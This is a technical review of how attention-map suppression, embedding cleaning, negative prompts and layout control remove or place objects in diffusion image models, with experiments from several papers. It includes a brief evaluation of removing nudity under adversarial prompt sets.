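He and Yao needed an attention map they could use while the image was still forming. Their method, Conceptrol, inserts a particular object from a reference photograph, such as someone's cat, and uses the attention map of the word "cat" to keep the object in the right place. To choose the best map, they took 300 image-prompt pairs, generated pictures from the prompts alone, and used an automatic segmentation tool to outline the target. They then compared each block's map with the outline at every step.

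The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen position on the object is brighter in the attention map than a randomly chosen position off it. The best block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 0.99, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The choice of block also affected the finished pictures. In SDXL, using the map from the best block instead of one from an early block raised a combined score for keeping the reference object's appearance and following the prompt from 0.356 to 0.524. An outline from a segmentation tool, which required generating the image twice, gave 0.526.

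AUC measures how well a map ranks all positions, so even an AUC of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that the brightest region is on the object. Suppose an object covers 200 of the 4,096 positions on a map. If the brightest 39 positions all lay outside the object and every other position were ranked correctly, the AUC would still be 0.99. IoU can instead understate a map's quality, because a badly chosen threshold lowers it even when the ranking is good.

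### When the map becomes reliable

In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the AUC stayed below 0.8 for most of the first ten of 50 steps. In FLUX, it passed 0.8 at the first step and had usually settled by the second. This is why He and Yao wait until the first 20% of steps are done before using the map in the two older models, but use it immediately in FLUX.

Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, followed the maps over time in more detail. They ran 60 prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with the same 16 starting noises, and computed a DAAM-style map at each of 30 steps. To measure how spread out a map is, they turned it into shares pᵢ that add up to 1 and calculated the entropy:

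H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is 8.3 when attention is spread evenly over 4,096 positions and 3.7 when it is spread evenly over 40. The researchers also measured how much the map changed from one step to the next. For "a bird on a branch", attention was broad at first and shifted a lot between steps, then changed only slightly later on. They divide the process into four phases, which they call a reading aid, and don't claim that the pattern holds for other models or samplers.

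In the older models, the attention map is least reliable early in generation, when the layout settles and suppression could have the most effect. He and Yao wait for a better map, which works for adding a reference object, but waiting would give an unwanted object time to form. An alternative is to generate the image once without suppression and take the region from the finished image. This doubles the computation and works only if the second run keeps the same layout.

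Early maps can still help predict whether an object will appear. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports that in FLUX, maps taken at the fifth step indicate which objects the model will draw successfully. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) adds a concept by changing the prompt partway through generation in SDXL. The concept's map tends to be stronger and more focused when the change is made at a point where such insertions usually succeed. Neither result applies directly to suppression, because once a method forces a word's attention weights to zero, the word's map is dark whether or not the object is there.

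### What a bright region does not prove

Researchers disagree about whether attention explains the images that diffusion models generate. Chefer and colleagues say earlier work treated cross-attention maps as a natural explanation. They object that the maps are misleading when the model leaves an object out. Once their method has made every object appear, they accept the maps as faithful because each one highlights the right object.

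Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, set a stricter standard. They argue that attention to a word inside the network does not imply that the final output depends on that word. Their alternative compares two noise predictions, one from the full caption and one from the caption without the word. For position i, with w for the word and c for the rest of the caption, they compute

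Iᵢ = ½ ∫ E[(ε̂ᵢ(c) − ε̂ᵢ(c, w))²] dα

where E is the average over random noise and the integral runs over noise levels α. The result is large where adding the word changes the prediction. Since the comparison uses whole captions, it also includes whatever the word contributes through later tokens, which its own attention map leaves out.

Kong and colleagues changed one word in the caption of each of two photographs and regenerated the images. The change had a clear effect on one image and little on the other. Their measure reflected this difference, but the attention maps did not. These are two chosen examples, so they show that attention can mislead, but not how often. Their measure can also miss a word's role, because if the rest of the caption already implies an object, the word that names it adds little and scores low, even though the model may be using it.

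Some evidence suggests that attention controls where content goes. He and Yao let only the target's region of the new picture attend to a reference photograph, and the object in the picture matched that region with an AUC of about 0.99. But the prompt also named the object, so it might have appeared there anyway. In the U-Net models, the photograph could affect the picture only through its own attention layer, which the restriction covered, whereas a word can also affect the picture through the tokens that come after it.

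Xiao and Legrady call attention maps a useful signal, but not ground-truth masks or a complete account of the mechanism. They warn that people may mistake the maps for proof of cause. A bright patch on the map for "glasses" means the positions there draw on that token, but the patch would look the same whether or not the end-of-text tokens were also supplying that content.

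## Experiments that suppress a word: when the content survives in other tokens

Testing whether attention makes an object appear requires changing the attention map and seeing what happens to the picture. Hertz and colleagues did this in 2022 with Imagen, Google's text-to-image model. They saved the maps from one run and used them in a second run with a different prompt. When they changed "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake", the cake kept its shape and the lemons in the background turned into pumpkins. Without the saved maps, the same starting noise gave a completely different cake. When they kept the maps from a picture of a bicycle in place for every step, a prompt for a car still produced a bicycle.

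Hertz and colleagues turn a single word up or down by re-weighting its attention map with the multiplier described earlier. They used this as a "fader", for example to vary the amount of snow on a mountain. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, and most show changes of degree, which are an easier test than removing an object completely.

### Why the glasses stay on

Li and colleagues generated 1,000 images from the prompt "a man without glasses" with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran an object detector over them. The detector's average confidence that glasses were present was 0.819. For the prompt "a face without glasses", it was only 0.122, so the rest of the prompt matters a great deal.

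Newer models still have this problem. Gautam and colleagues measure it as the confidence that a thing is present when the prompt asks for it, minus the confidence when the prompt rules it out. A perfect model would score close to 1. FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored at most 0.038, and GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09.

To find out where the glasses come from, Li and colleagues set different parts of the model's input to zero.

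| What they set to zero | What happened |
|---|---|
| The embedding of "glasses" | Glasses remained |
| All end-of-text embeddings | Glasses remained |
| Both | The average score fell from 0.819 to 0.084 |
| The attention map of "glasses" | Glasses remained |

Only the third row has a score behind it. The others rest on example pictures.

The first and last rows are nearly the same test, because either change stops the token from adding anything to the image. The end-of-text tokens can still supply the glasses, as the arithmetic predicts. The third row confirms this, because the glasses disappear only when both sources are gone. But zeroing both often changed other things in the picture too, so general damage to the image may explain some of the fall.

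The second row shows that the word can also supply the glasses without the end-of-text tokens. Studies seem to disagree about which of the two matters more. Yi and colleagues found that the end-of-text tokens override the words when the two conflict. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that the words take precedence, and that the padding carries less information, mostly about style. Because either source can be enough to produce glasses, the ranking matters less to someone trying to remove them.

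Li and colleagues found that most of a prompt's end-of-text tokens are nearly identical. When they replaced all the word embeddings in 50 prompts with end-of-text embeddings, the match between image and prompt fell only from 0.821 to 0.767. However, *STEDiff* (2026) reports that the later padding tokens differ more from the first end-of-text token when the prompt describes something complex. It also warns that the padding embeddings are so entangled that nobody can edit one concept in them in isolation.

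Li and colleagues tested a simple shortcut, and the results support this. They treated the average of the padding embeddings as the content to remove, which lowered the score for glasses only from 0.805 to 0.627. Zeroing the embedding of "glasses" as well lowered it to 0.489.

### Longer prompts have more hiding places

Zeroing both "glasses" and the end-of-text tokens works less well when the prompt continues after "glasses". When Li and colleagues had ChatGPT add 8, 16 or 32 descriptive words to the prompt, the scores after zeroing were 0.393, 0.455 and 0.427, compared with 0.084 for the short prompt. They conclude that the added words had picked up information about the glasses, as CLIP's left-to-right encoder allows. They give no scores for the longer prompts without zeroing, so it isn't clear how much zeroing still helped.

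The method still worked on the prompt "A man with a beard wearing glasses and a hat in blue ...", where most of the words name visible things, so length alone doesn't cause the failure. Li and colleagues therefore recommend short, concrete prompts without long abstract descriptions. Concrete prompts may work better because a word like "hat" depends less on the words before it for its meaning than a vague word does.

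A word's meaning only sometimes spreads to other words in the prompt. *Follow the Flow* (2025) reports that information passed between different items in a prompt in 11% of cases. In "a pool by a table", for example, "pool" can turn the table into a billiard table. At that rate, most later words would carry none of the suppressed word's meaning, but a long prompt contains many of them, and one may be enough to bring the glasses back.

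### Cleaning the embeddings, then suppressing attention

Because zeroing everything damages the picture, Li and colleagues developed a gentler method, often called SuppressEOT. It has two steps.

The first step uses singular value decomposition to find and shrink the strongest components of the embeddings of "glasses" and the end-of-text tokens. A component with a strength of 0.1 barely changes, to 0.09, while one with a strength of 5 shrinks to 0.03. To check that the strongest components encode the glasses, Li and colleagues deleted the top two, and the glasses disappeared from the image. When they deleted the 70 weakest instead, the glasses stayed.

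The strong components probably hold information about more than the glasses, since the end-of-text tokens summarize the whole prompt, including the man. He presumably still appears in the image because the first step doesn't change the embedding of "man". When Li and colleagues gradually increased the suppression, the glasses disappeared only after the remaining information had fallen below a certain level, so suppression that is slightly too weak may seem to have no effect.

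The second step works on the attention maps. At each of the first 20 denoising steps, the method runs the network with the original embeddings and again with the cleaned ones, and compares the maps. With A for the original maps and Â for the new ones, it computes

L = ‖Â(man) − A(man)‖² − 0.5 · ‖Â(glasses) − A(glasses)‖²

It then adjusts the embeddings ten times per step to lower L. The first term of L, the preserving loss, keeps the map of "man" close to the original. The second, the suppressing loss, pushes the map of "glasses" away from the original. The whole process takes about half a minute per image.

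Li and colleagues compared the method with others on 100 captions from COCO with random target objects, and on 50 captions about cars. These are the average detection scores for the unwanted object:

| Method | Random targets | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 0.451 | 0.664 |
| Re-weighting the word's map | 0.339 | 0.634 |
| Negative prompt | 0.141 | 0.513 |
| Full method | 0.132 | 0.042 |

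Re-weighting did little, especially for cars. On random targets, an ordinary negative prompt did almost as well as the full method; the gap was 0.009 on 100 captions, which is too small to mean much. The full method was far better on cars. In a survey about the car pictures, 20 volunteers choosing among eight options picked its results 39.75% of the time, compared with 4.75% for the negative prompt and 3% for re-weighting.

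### Which step does the work

The best evidence for attention suppression comes from testing the parts of the method separately.

| | Without the suppressing loss | With the suppressing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.451 | Not tested |
| Cleaned embeddings | 0.367 | 0.069 |
| Cleaned embeddings and preserving loss | 0.333 | 0.132 |

Cleaning the embeddings lowers the score only a little. Adding the suppressing loss lowers it much more. This supports the idea that attention suppression works once the content has been cleaned out of the other tokens that carry it.

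Li and colleagues tested the suppressing loss without the preserving loss, but never without the cleaning, so the case is weaker than it looks. The loss might have worked just as well on the original embeddings. Zeroing the attention map failed, which suggests otherwise, but that was a different operation, and the only evidence of its failure is example pictures.

The suppressing loss lowers L whenever the map of "glasses" differs from the original, whether the map becomes darker or brighter. It changes the map only through the embeddings, which supply both the keys and the values, so the content that each token adds changes along with its attention, as Li and colleagues point out. The adjustments also reach the end-of-text tokens, so the second step may be continuing what the first step began. The result is good evidence that the combined method works, but weaker evidence that lowering attention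 works by itself.

Some of the fall also comes with greater changes to the original picture. Without the preserving loss, the score was lowest, at 0.069, but the structural similarity to the original picture was only 0.407. Adding the preserving loss raised the similarity to 0.552 but let some of the unwanted content back in.

Park, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Negation without Confusion*, later tested SuppressEOT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts that rule something out. The average on TIFA, a score based on questions about the picture, rose only from 0.460 to 0.484, and the score for prompts with "without" rose from 0.166 to 0.250. A standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, worsened from 195 to 208. The researchers had an interest in the comparison because they were promoting their own method, which reached 0.595 on average and 0.458 on "without" prompts. Still,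 SuppressEOT's gains in this test are much smaller than those in the original study.

Their explanation is that some content comes from words the user wants to keep. In "a bakery without bread", even after everything "bread" contributes is removed, the model will still draw loaves on the shelves because of the word "bakery".

### When the unwanted content has no word of its own

The prompt "A photo of Charlie Chaplin" doesn't mention a moustache, but Stable Diffusion almost always draws one. The attention map for his name is bright over the moustache. The prompt has no separate word for the moustache that could be suppressed, and suppressing the name would remove Chaplin too.

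*Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content*, by Koh, Hong and colleagues, studies ten pairs of strongly entangled items, including Steve Jobs and glasses, Superman and his cape, and a bed and its pillow. To check that the first item already implies the second, Koh and colleagues compared the end-of-text token's value vectors for "Steve Jobs" and "Steve Jobs with glasses". The vectors differed by 59% of the original's length, compared with 102% for "man" and "man with glasses". The change may be smaller for Steve Jobs because his name already implies glasses, or because a famous name dominates the end-of-text token whatever one adds to the prompt. Testing "Steve Jobs with a hat" would help to separate these explanations.

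Their method takes the embedding of the unwanted word, such as "moustache", and calls it the delta vector, δ. It then inserts an extra token beside "Charlie Chaplin". If e is the embedding of the name, the extra token gets

key from e + 1.3δ, value from e − 1.3δ

The key gives the token a score at each position equal to the name's score plus 1.3 times the score for "moustache", so the token attracts attention wherever a moustache would appear. The value then supplies content for Chaplin with less moustache. The token is a competing token of the kind described earlier, with a value vector that points away from the unwanted content.

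An invented example shows why the method needs both changes. Suppose that, at a position on the upper lip, the name gets half of the attention and has a moustache content of 0.6, while the other tokens have no moustache content. The total is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Suppose also that the changed key doubles the extra token's share of attention relative to the name's, and that the changed value has a moustache content of −0.2. The last column gives the scores that Koh and colleagues measured with an object detector when they tested the two changes separately.

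| Change to the extra token | Moustache content in the example | Measured detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Key only | 0.45 | 0.049 |
| Value only | 0.13 | 0.037 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.012 |

With only the key changed, the extra token takes attention away from the name but carries the same moustache content, so the amount of that content increases. In the real test, the name's attention to the area also fell, and the content still appeared. Moving attention from one token to another therefore doesn't remove content that both tokens carry.

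On the ten pairs, with 100 images each and a different detector, the results were:

| Method | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.314 |
| Re-weighting | 0.392 |
| SuppressEOT | 0.389 |
| Negative prompt | 0.265 |
| Delta vector | 0.113 |

Re-weighting and SuppressEOT did worse than no suppression. This may be partly because both need a word to act on. Koh and colleagues had to add "without glasses" to the prompt, which introduced the content that the methods then had to remove. The comparison shows that these methods suit a different problem, and they may still work when the user has already written the unwanted word.

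The delta-vector method has its own limits. Koh and colleagues selected the ten pairs because the unwanted content appeared so reliably, and all of them use the simple prompt "A photo of" something. The user must name both the unwanted content and the word that brings it in. Removing Van Gogh's style from his own paintings worked only "to some extent". However, the method changes only selected parts of the picture, which helps keep the rest intact. Its structural similarity to the original was 0.697, compared with 0.528 for the negative prompt.

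It is also unclear how accurately the extra token's map locates an object. In one picture of Steve Jobs, the map overlapped with his glasses by an IoU of 0.037, compared with 0.032 for the word "glasses". Both values are close to zero, although Koh and colleagues present the difference as an improvement.

A word's embedding can also be a poor guide to what a model has learned. Koh and colleagues used DreamBooth, which trains a model on a few photos of a particular object, to teach Stable Diffusion a bowl with berries in it. Subtracting the embedding of "berry" removed the berries but slightly changed the bowl. They got better results by fitting δ to a photo with the unwanted area marked. In a survey, 73.2% of people preferred the fitted version.

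### Suppressing a concept in some heads

All these methods treat a token's attention as a single thing, although each layer has several attention heads. Park and colleagues asked whether some heads matter more than others for a given concept. They chose 34 concepts, such as animals, materials and colours, with ten words for each. While Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 2,100 images, they checked at every step which concept drew the most attention in each of the 128 heads, and gave that concept a point for that head. A concept's points across all the heads make up its "head relevance vector".

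They then weakened the heads one after another by multiplying their maps for every word in the prompt by −2. A copper object lost its copper look after they weakened the 11 most relevant heads. When they started with the least relevant heads, it took 71. In SDXL, which has about 1,300 heads, a sofa disappeared after 211 heads when they started with the most relevant and after 711 when they started with the least relevant. Random orders showed almost no such difference on average, so the ranking carries information about the concept.

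Park and colleagues removed the content without changing the start and end-of-text tokens, whereas Li and colleagues found that zeroing a word's map wasn't enough. The negative multiplier can explain the difference, since it can cancel what the end-of-text tokens add, as in the earlier arithmetic. In two examples with different multipliers, Park and colleagues found that weakening worked well below zero, which fits this explanation.

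Adjusting attention heads can also suppress one meaning of a word and keep another. Given "A vase in lavender color", Stable Diffusion often draws the plant. Park and colleagues turned up the heads for colours and turned down the heads for plants, but only for the word "lavender". Across ten prompts of this kind, with ten images each, human judges found misreadings in 63.0% of the original images and 15.9% of the adjusted ones.

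The method sometimes failed. With "A single rusted nut", it removed the edible nut, but no metal nut took its place. In SDXL, it removed the flowers from pictures of "A rose-colored vase", but the rose colour tended to spread over most of the picture. This looks like redirection of the colour to other objects, although the method was also strengthening colour here. Park and colleagues suspect that some of the multipliers were too large. For facial expressions, the method found no useful ranking of attention heads.

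### Removing what attention writes

If several tokens carry the same content, one can leave the attention weights alone and change what all the tokens are able to add. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start by dividing each head's work into two parts. With c for the token embeddings, a head adds

Δz = A · c · W

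to the image features. A holds the attention weights, and the fixed matrix W, which combines the value matrix with the layer's output matrix, determines what each token writes.

They split W into components with singular value decomposition. Each component i looks for one direction uᵢ in the embedding, multiplies what it finds by a strength σᵢ, and writes one pattern into the image. To find the components for Van Gogh's style, Bae and colleagues take two prompts, such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style", and average the token embeddings of each. Every component then gets the score

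σᵢ · (c̄(style)·uᵢ − c̄(plain)·uᵢ)

The components with the largest scores, positive or negative, respond most to the style. Removing the top 15 to 20% across all heads eliminated the concept from the pictures, while removing more than 30% could harm their overall quality.

Each head applies the same W to every token, so deleting a component removes it for the word itself, the end-of-text tokens and any other word that carries the concept. Nobody needs to know which token holds the content, so this avoids the problem that made the simpler methods fail.

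Li and colleagues had also tried applying their two losses to the value vectors instead of the attention maps. The pictures came out badly, probably because each embedding contains information about other words. Bae and colleagues change only selected directions, which may be why they had more success.

The selected components still encode more than the target concept. When Bae and colleagues kept only the components for neon light, the model produced glowing outlines, and when they kept only those for nudity, it produced complete human figures. Deleting the nudity components sometimes produced clothed people and other times removed the people entirely, leaving empty scenes.

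They also tested the method on prompts that tend to produce nudity, many of them designed to get around safeguards. They deleted the top 20% of components in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an automatic detector to count the images with nudity.

| Set of prompts | Unmodified | After deleting components |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 25.0% | 4.2% |
| P4D | 69.8% | 18.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell, 16-token version | 97.9% | 41.1% |

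RECE, which rewrites the model's weights with a formula, did much better on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, at 10.5%. Bae and colleagues choose which components to delete by comparing ordinary prompts with and without the concept. An adversarial prompt may reach the same content through components that this comparison ranks too low to delete.

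## Experiments on where and when suppression acts: content that moves or newly appears

Suppression can also fail because it acts at the wrong time or in the wrong part of the image. The most detailed evidence on timing comes from Ban and colleagues, who studied negative prompts in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 denoising steps in every experiment. A negative prompt isn't strictly attention suppression, because it doesn't lower the main prompt's attention weights, but its own attention maps show which part of the image it acts on at each step.

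### Why negative prompts act late

Ban and colleagues built their maps the way DAAM does, but looked at each step separately instead of adding the steps up. When the main prompt asked for a woman with glasses, the map for "glasses" was bright on her head within the first four steps. When "glasses" was in the negative prompt, its map didn't settle on her head until the eighth step. Similarly, the map for "rusty" in a negative prompt settled on a coin only after the coin had taken shape.

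The delay arises because the two predictions are combined only by subtraction. The negative prediction is made without the word "woman", so it can place the glasses on her face only once the latent contains the beginnings of a face. Before that, the network starts to form a pair wherever it normally would for the prompt "glasses", often in the middle of the picture.

To put a number on the timing, Ban and colleagues compared the negative word with the most closely related word in the main prompt, such as "glasses" with "woman":

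rₜ = Σₖ ‖Fₖ(glasses)‖ / Σₖ ‖Fₖ(woman)‖

Fₖ is a word's attention map in layer k at step t, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the map's squared values. The experiment used 10 prompt pairs with 10 starting noises. For nouns, the ratio began near 1, peaked at the fifth step and then fell. For adjectives, it began below 1 and levelled off around the tenth step.

The ratio shows when a negative prompt is strongest but not where it acts, because a map that is bright in the wrong place gives the same ratio as one equally bright on the face. The claim that attention starts in the wrong place and then moves to the right one therefore rests on example maps. Ban and colleagues attribute the ratio's fall after step 5 to the object disappearing, but the ratio would also fall if the map for "woman" grew brighter.

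### Cancelling an object

Ban and colleagues propose that a negative prompt removes an object by cancelling it. If, at one position, the prediction for the main prompt contains an amount a of potted plant and the prediction for the negative prompt contains an amount b, then with a guidance scale of 7.5 the combined prediction contains 7.5a − 6.5b, which is zero when b is about 1.15 times a. If the negative prediction places the plant at a different position, it doesn't cancel the original plant, and it pushes the other position away from a plant that was never there.

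In one successful removal, the negative map reached the plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed one, the plant was in the lower right corner and the map didn't reach it until step 8. By then the plant was nearly complete, and only its finer details changed. Ban and colleagues show just two successes and two failures, so these maps only illustrate the idea.

A better test varied the step at which the negative prompt began and counted how many consecutive steps it needed to remove the object. In one example, a prompt that began at step 1 needed about 10 steps, and one that began at step 6 needed about 4. Both removed the object at around step 9 or 10, which suggests that applying the prompt during the first five steps contributed almost nothing. When the negative prompt began after step 11, it couldn't remove the object.

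### Reverse activation

A negative prompt applied only in the early steps can introduce the object it names. In one example, a prompt produced a picture without glasses, but when Ban and colleagues used "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps, the finished picture contained glasses. They call this reverse activation.

Their explanation treats the possible pictures as a landscape in which natural-looking pictures lie low. A plain sky and a sky with a clear Eiffel Tower both lie low, but a sky with a blurred half-tower looks unnatural and forms a ridge between them. Without a prompt for the tower, generation slides back to plain sky instead of crossing the ridge.

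A negative prompt for the tower subtracts a tower-shaped pattern from the sky. Ban and colleagues argue that this marks out a tower as well as adding the pattern would. The network then responds to the shape, and even the prediction for the main prompt begins to contain more of the tower, which they call the inducing effect. As long as the negative prompt stays on, it cancels the growing tower. If it stops after a few steps, the pull towards the tower continues from one step to the next (the "momentum effect"), and the tower appears.

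They tested the inducing effect by measuring how much of the main prediction ε(p) lies along the negative prediction ε(n):

P = (ε(p)·ε(n) / ‖ε(n)‖²) · ε(n)

Across 5 prompt pairs with 10 starting noises each, this component was larger with the negative prompt than without it. In the comparison for the momentum effect, noise predictions at consecutive steps were up to 99.5% similar during the first 25 steps.

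Neither test isolates the object. The prediction ε(n) estimates all the noise in the latent, most of which is unrelated to the tower. The difference between ε(n) and the prediction for an empty prompt would be a cleaner measure of "tower". Consecutive latents also share most of their noise, so consecutive predictions should be very similar whether or not an object is forming. The explanation is plausible, but the only direct evidence for reverse activation is two sets of example pictures, with no count of how often it happens. Reverse activation also depends on switching the negative prompt off early, and most people leave it on throughout.

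### Waiting until step 5

Ban and colleagues' proposed remedy is to use the negative prompt only in steps 5 to 15. They took 1,000 captions from each of six datasets, generated pictures with five starting noises per caption, and had GPT-4V list the objects in each picture. They then regenerated the pictures with a negative prompt to try to remove those objects.

| Judge | Removed, steps 5 to 15 | Removed, all steps | Ratio stated in the paper | Steps 5 to 15 judged closer to the original |
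|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.2% | 63.5% | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| Human raters | 65.1% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 88.5% |

The paper's caption swaps the two removal columns, which would make the shorter window better at removing objects. This must be a mistake, because the paper defines the ratio as the removal rate of the shorter window divided by that of full-length use, and 54.2 divided by 63.5 gives the stated 85%. The figures for the individual datasets also fit this reading. In the conference version, *When and How Do Negative Prompts Take Effect?*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) recommend the method because it changes the background very little, which is the advantage shown in the last column.

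So the remedy removes the object less often but keeps more of the original picture. Even when suppression was applied throughout generation, the object remained in 20 to 37% of cases, depending on the judge. The experiment can't show whether waiting prevents reverse activation, because the objects were already in the pictures at the start. Testing that would require starting with pictures that lack the object and counting how many gain it.

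### Later tests of negative prompts

Newer models also produce things that a negative prompt rules out. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) shows pink elephants, gorillas and white bears appearing in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 despite negative prompts naming them. However, the main prompts named the animals too, in sentences such as "A pink elephant cannot be seen anywhere". Guidance amplifies that mention, so the negative prompt had to cancel an elephant the main prompt was helping to create. The examples are selected failures, with no failure rate given, and they don't show reverse activation.

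Another possible cause of the failures in the SDXL examples is the small number of sampling steps. For their main experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues used a version of SDXL that runs in only four steps, and ordinary negative prompts tend to fail in such models. This explanation would apply only if they used the same version for these examples.

*Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* (2024) reports that a negative prompt that works for one starting noise can fail for another, as expected if the negative prediction must locate the object early enough to suppress it. *ContrastiveCFG* (2024), which proposes a modified form of negative guidance, reports that its method may suppress only some of the attributes when the negative prompt names several.

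An experiment with Stable Diffusion 3.5 provides some support for the importance of timing. In *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*, Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025) tried to generate unusual things, such as a new type of pet. At each generation step, they used an AI model that can interpret images to identify what was in the estimated picture, then added its answer, such as "cat", to the negative prompt. When they instead applied the full list of words from the first step, with the same starting noise, the results were more conventional. For example, a bag with flower ornaments became something like an ordinary plastic bag.

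Since the words and the starting noise were the same, the difference must come from when each word was introduced. Golan and colleagues also found that little was lost if they stopped using the image-reading model after the first 10 to 15 of 28 steps, which is roughly when Ban and colleagues' window ends. But Golan and colleagues were looking for novelty, and a more conventional bag doesn't show that a negative prompt created the thing it named.

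The largest recent study measures a different kind of backfiring. Gautam and colleagues looked for inversion, where an object appears when the prompt excludes it but not when the prompt includes it. They found essentially none in more than 450,000 evaluations, and a blinded study with nine annotators gave the same result. This doesn't rule out reverse activation, because both prompts in each pair mention the object, such as a lamp. If mentioning a lamp made it appear, both prompts would produce one, and the pair would count as a failure to suppress. Detecting that effect requires a third prompt that doesn't mention the lamp, such as "a desk". Nobody appears to have repeated the reverse-activation experiment on a newer model.

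### Making an object form in a chosen place

Evidence on where suppression acts comes mostly from layout control, which uses suppression to put an object where the user wants it. The user draws a box for "dog", and the method weakens attention to that word everywhere outside the box. Suppressing "glasses" only on a man's face is the same operation, with the rest of the picture as the box. If objects readily form in the box, glasses might also form elsewhere in the picture.

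Mao and Wang raise the word's scores inside the box, most at its centre, and set them to −∞ outside. They tested this on 6,000 COCO captions with one or two objects each. They counted an attempt as successful if a detector found the right kind of object and its bounding box overlapped the requested one with an IoU above 0.5.

| Requested box | Unmodified Stable Diffusion | With the method |
|---|---|---|
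| All | 12.1% | 22.3% |
| Small | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Medium | 8.1% | 22.4% |
| Large | 39.4% | 56.2% |
| Near the centre | 24.2% | 37.0% |
| Far from the centre | 2.3% | 9.8% |

The method nearly doubled the success rate, but it still failed in more than three-quarters of cases. Unmodified Stable Diffusion did best with large boxes near the centre because it tends to put objects there. The evaluation also uses only the detected object that fits the box best, so a second dog outside the box doesn't affect the result. The evaluation therefore can't show whether setting the attention scores to −∞ kept the dog out of the rest of the picture.

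He and colleagues, who mask the word after the softmax, used a stricter measure. In 1,095 COCO scenes with two to four objects, the share of detected objects that matched a requested box rose from 9.4% to 25.7% in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Stray objects lower this figure, so the rise suggests fewer objects formed in the wrong place. They also tried prompts such as "a blue backpack and a red chair", assigning each object to one half of the picture. Human judges found a missing or incorrect object in 28.2% of the original pictures and 7.4% of the controlled ones. A word can evidently still produce its object when it is masked from half the picture. But He and colleagues also multiplied the words' weights inside their boxes by 10, which probably helped a great deal.

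### Moving attention and moving objects

Attention can move without an object following it. Chen, Laina and Vedaldi (2023), in *Training-Free Layout Control with Cross-Attention Guidance*, compared two ways of steering objects into boxes. The first, forward guidance, edits a word's attention map directly:

A′ᵤ = (1 − λ) · Aᵤ + λ · gᵤ · Σᵥ Aᵥ

Here Aᵤ is the word's weight at position u, and the sum is its total weight over the picture. The function g is close to zero outside the box and adds up to 1 over the picture. With λ = 0.8, the paper's value, each position outside the box keeps about a fifth of its weight and the rest moves inside. A word with a total weight of 2.0, 0.5 of it in the box, ends up with about 1.7 inside and 0.3 outside. A final softmax over the tokens then makes the weights at each position add up to 1 again.

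The second way, backward guidance, changes the latent to lower a penalty:

E = (1 − (weight inside the box / total weight))²

In the same example, the penalty starts at 0.56 and would reach zero if all the word's attention were inside the box. Because the latent supplies the queries for every token, changing it also shifts the other tokens' attention maps. Chen and colleagues update the latent five times at each of the first 10 steps.

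They tested both on 1,000 prompts describing two objects in a particular arrangement, such as one to the left of the other.

| Method | Both objects present | Correct arrangement when both are present |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27.4% | 59.8% |
| Forward guidance, object words only | 25.9% | 90.7% |
| Forward guidance, also start and end-of-text tokens | 27.6% | 95.0% |
| Backward guidance | 38.8% | 96.9% |
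| Backward guidance with a selected starting noise | 43.7% | 96.9% |

When both objects appeared, forward guidance usually put them in the right places, which is good evidence that attention affects where things form. But the guidance didn't make the objects appear more often. In nearly three-quarters of the pictures, at least one object was missing even though its word had plenty of attention inside the box.

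Chen and colleagues give three reasons why editing one word's attention map isn't enough. Other words in the prompt carry some of that word's meaning, and their maps remain unedited. The maps for the end-of-text tokens are bright over all the main objects, and the start token's map is bright over the background. The starting noise also favours a certain layout. With the same noise, the prompts "an image of a dog" and "an image of a cat" produce animals in the same place. Suppressing "dog" there may therefore leave a spot where the model still tends to place something.

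*LoCo* (2023), which proposes a competing method, describes the best layout control without retraining as still lacking precision. For removal, the larger problem is that these methods do more than suppress. Mao and Wang raise the word's scores in the box, He and colleagues multiply its weights, and Chen and colleagues reward attention there or move it there directly. None of them reports what happens when the word is suppressed outside the box without being strengthened inside it. Their results show that an object can form in a new place when a method directs it there, but not that it would form there without that direction.

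### Refilling a cleared area

An object can also reappear in the area it was removed from. *Attentive Eraser* addresses this problem in existing images, where the user marks the object to delete. The method prevents every position from attending to the marked area, so the new content there has to come from the background. If the background contains a similar object, that object then attracts much of the attention and may reappear in the cleared area.

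To prevent this, the method evens out the attention from the cleared area by multiplying the scores by a factor below 1 before the softmax, but only in the early steps. For example, suppose a cleared position gives 0.75 of its attention to one position on a similar object and 0.25 to one position on plain background. Halving the scores changes the weights to about 0.63 and 0.37. A real picture usually has many more background positions than positions on the similar object, so evening out the weights shifts much more of the total towards the background.

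Changing the attention wasn't always enough to remove the object. The method therefore also makes two noise predictions at each step, ε with normal self-attention and ε′ with the altered version, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε + s · (ε′ − ε)

This has the same form as classifier-free guidance, with s setting the strength of the removal. The method was tested on 10,000 pictures from the OpenImages collection. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding it to a standard editing procedure gave these results:

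| Measure | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality in the cleared area (lower is better) | 15.58 | 5.84 |
| Variation between repeated attempts (lower is better) | 0.135 | 0.073 |
| Match between the cleared area and the word "background" (higher is better) | 22.05 | 23.56 |
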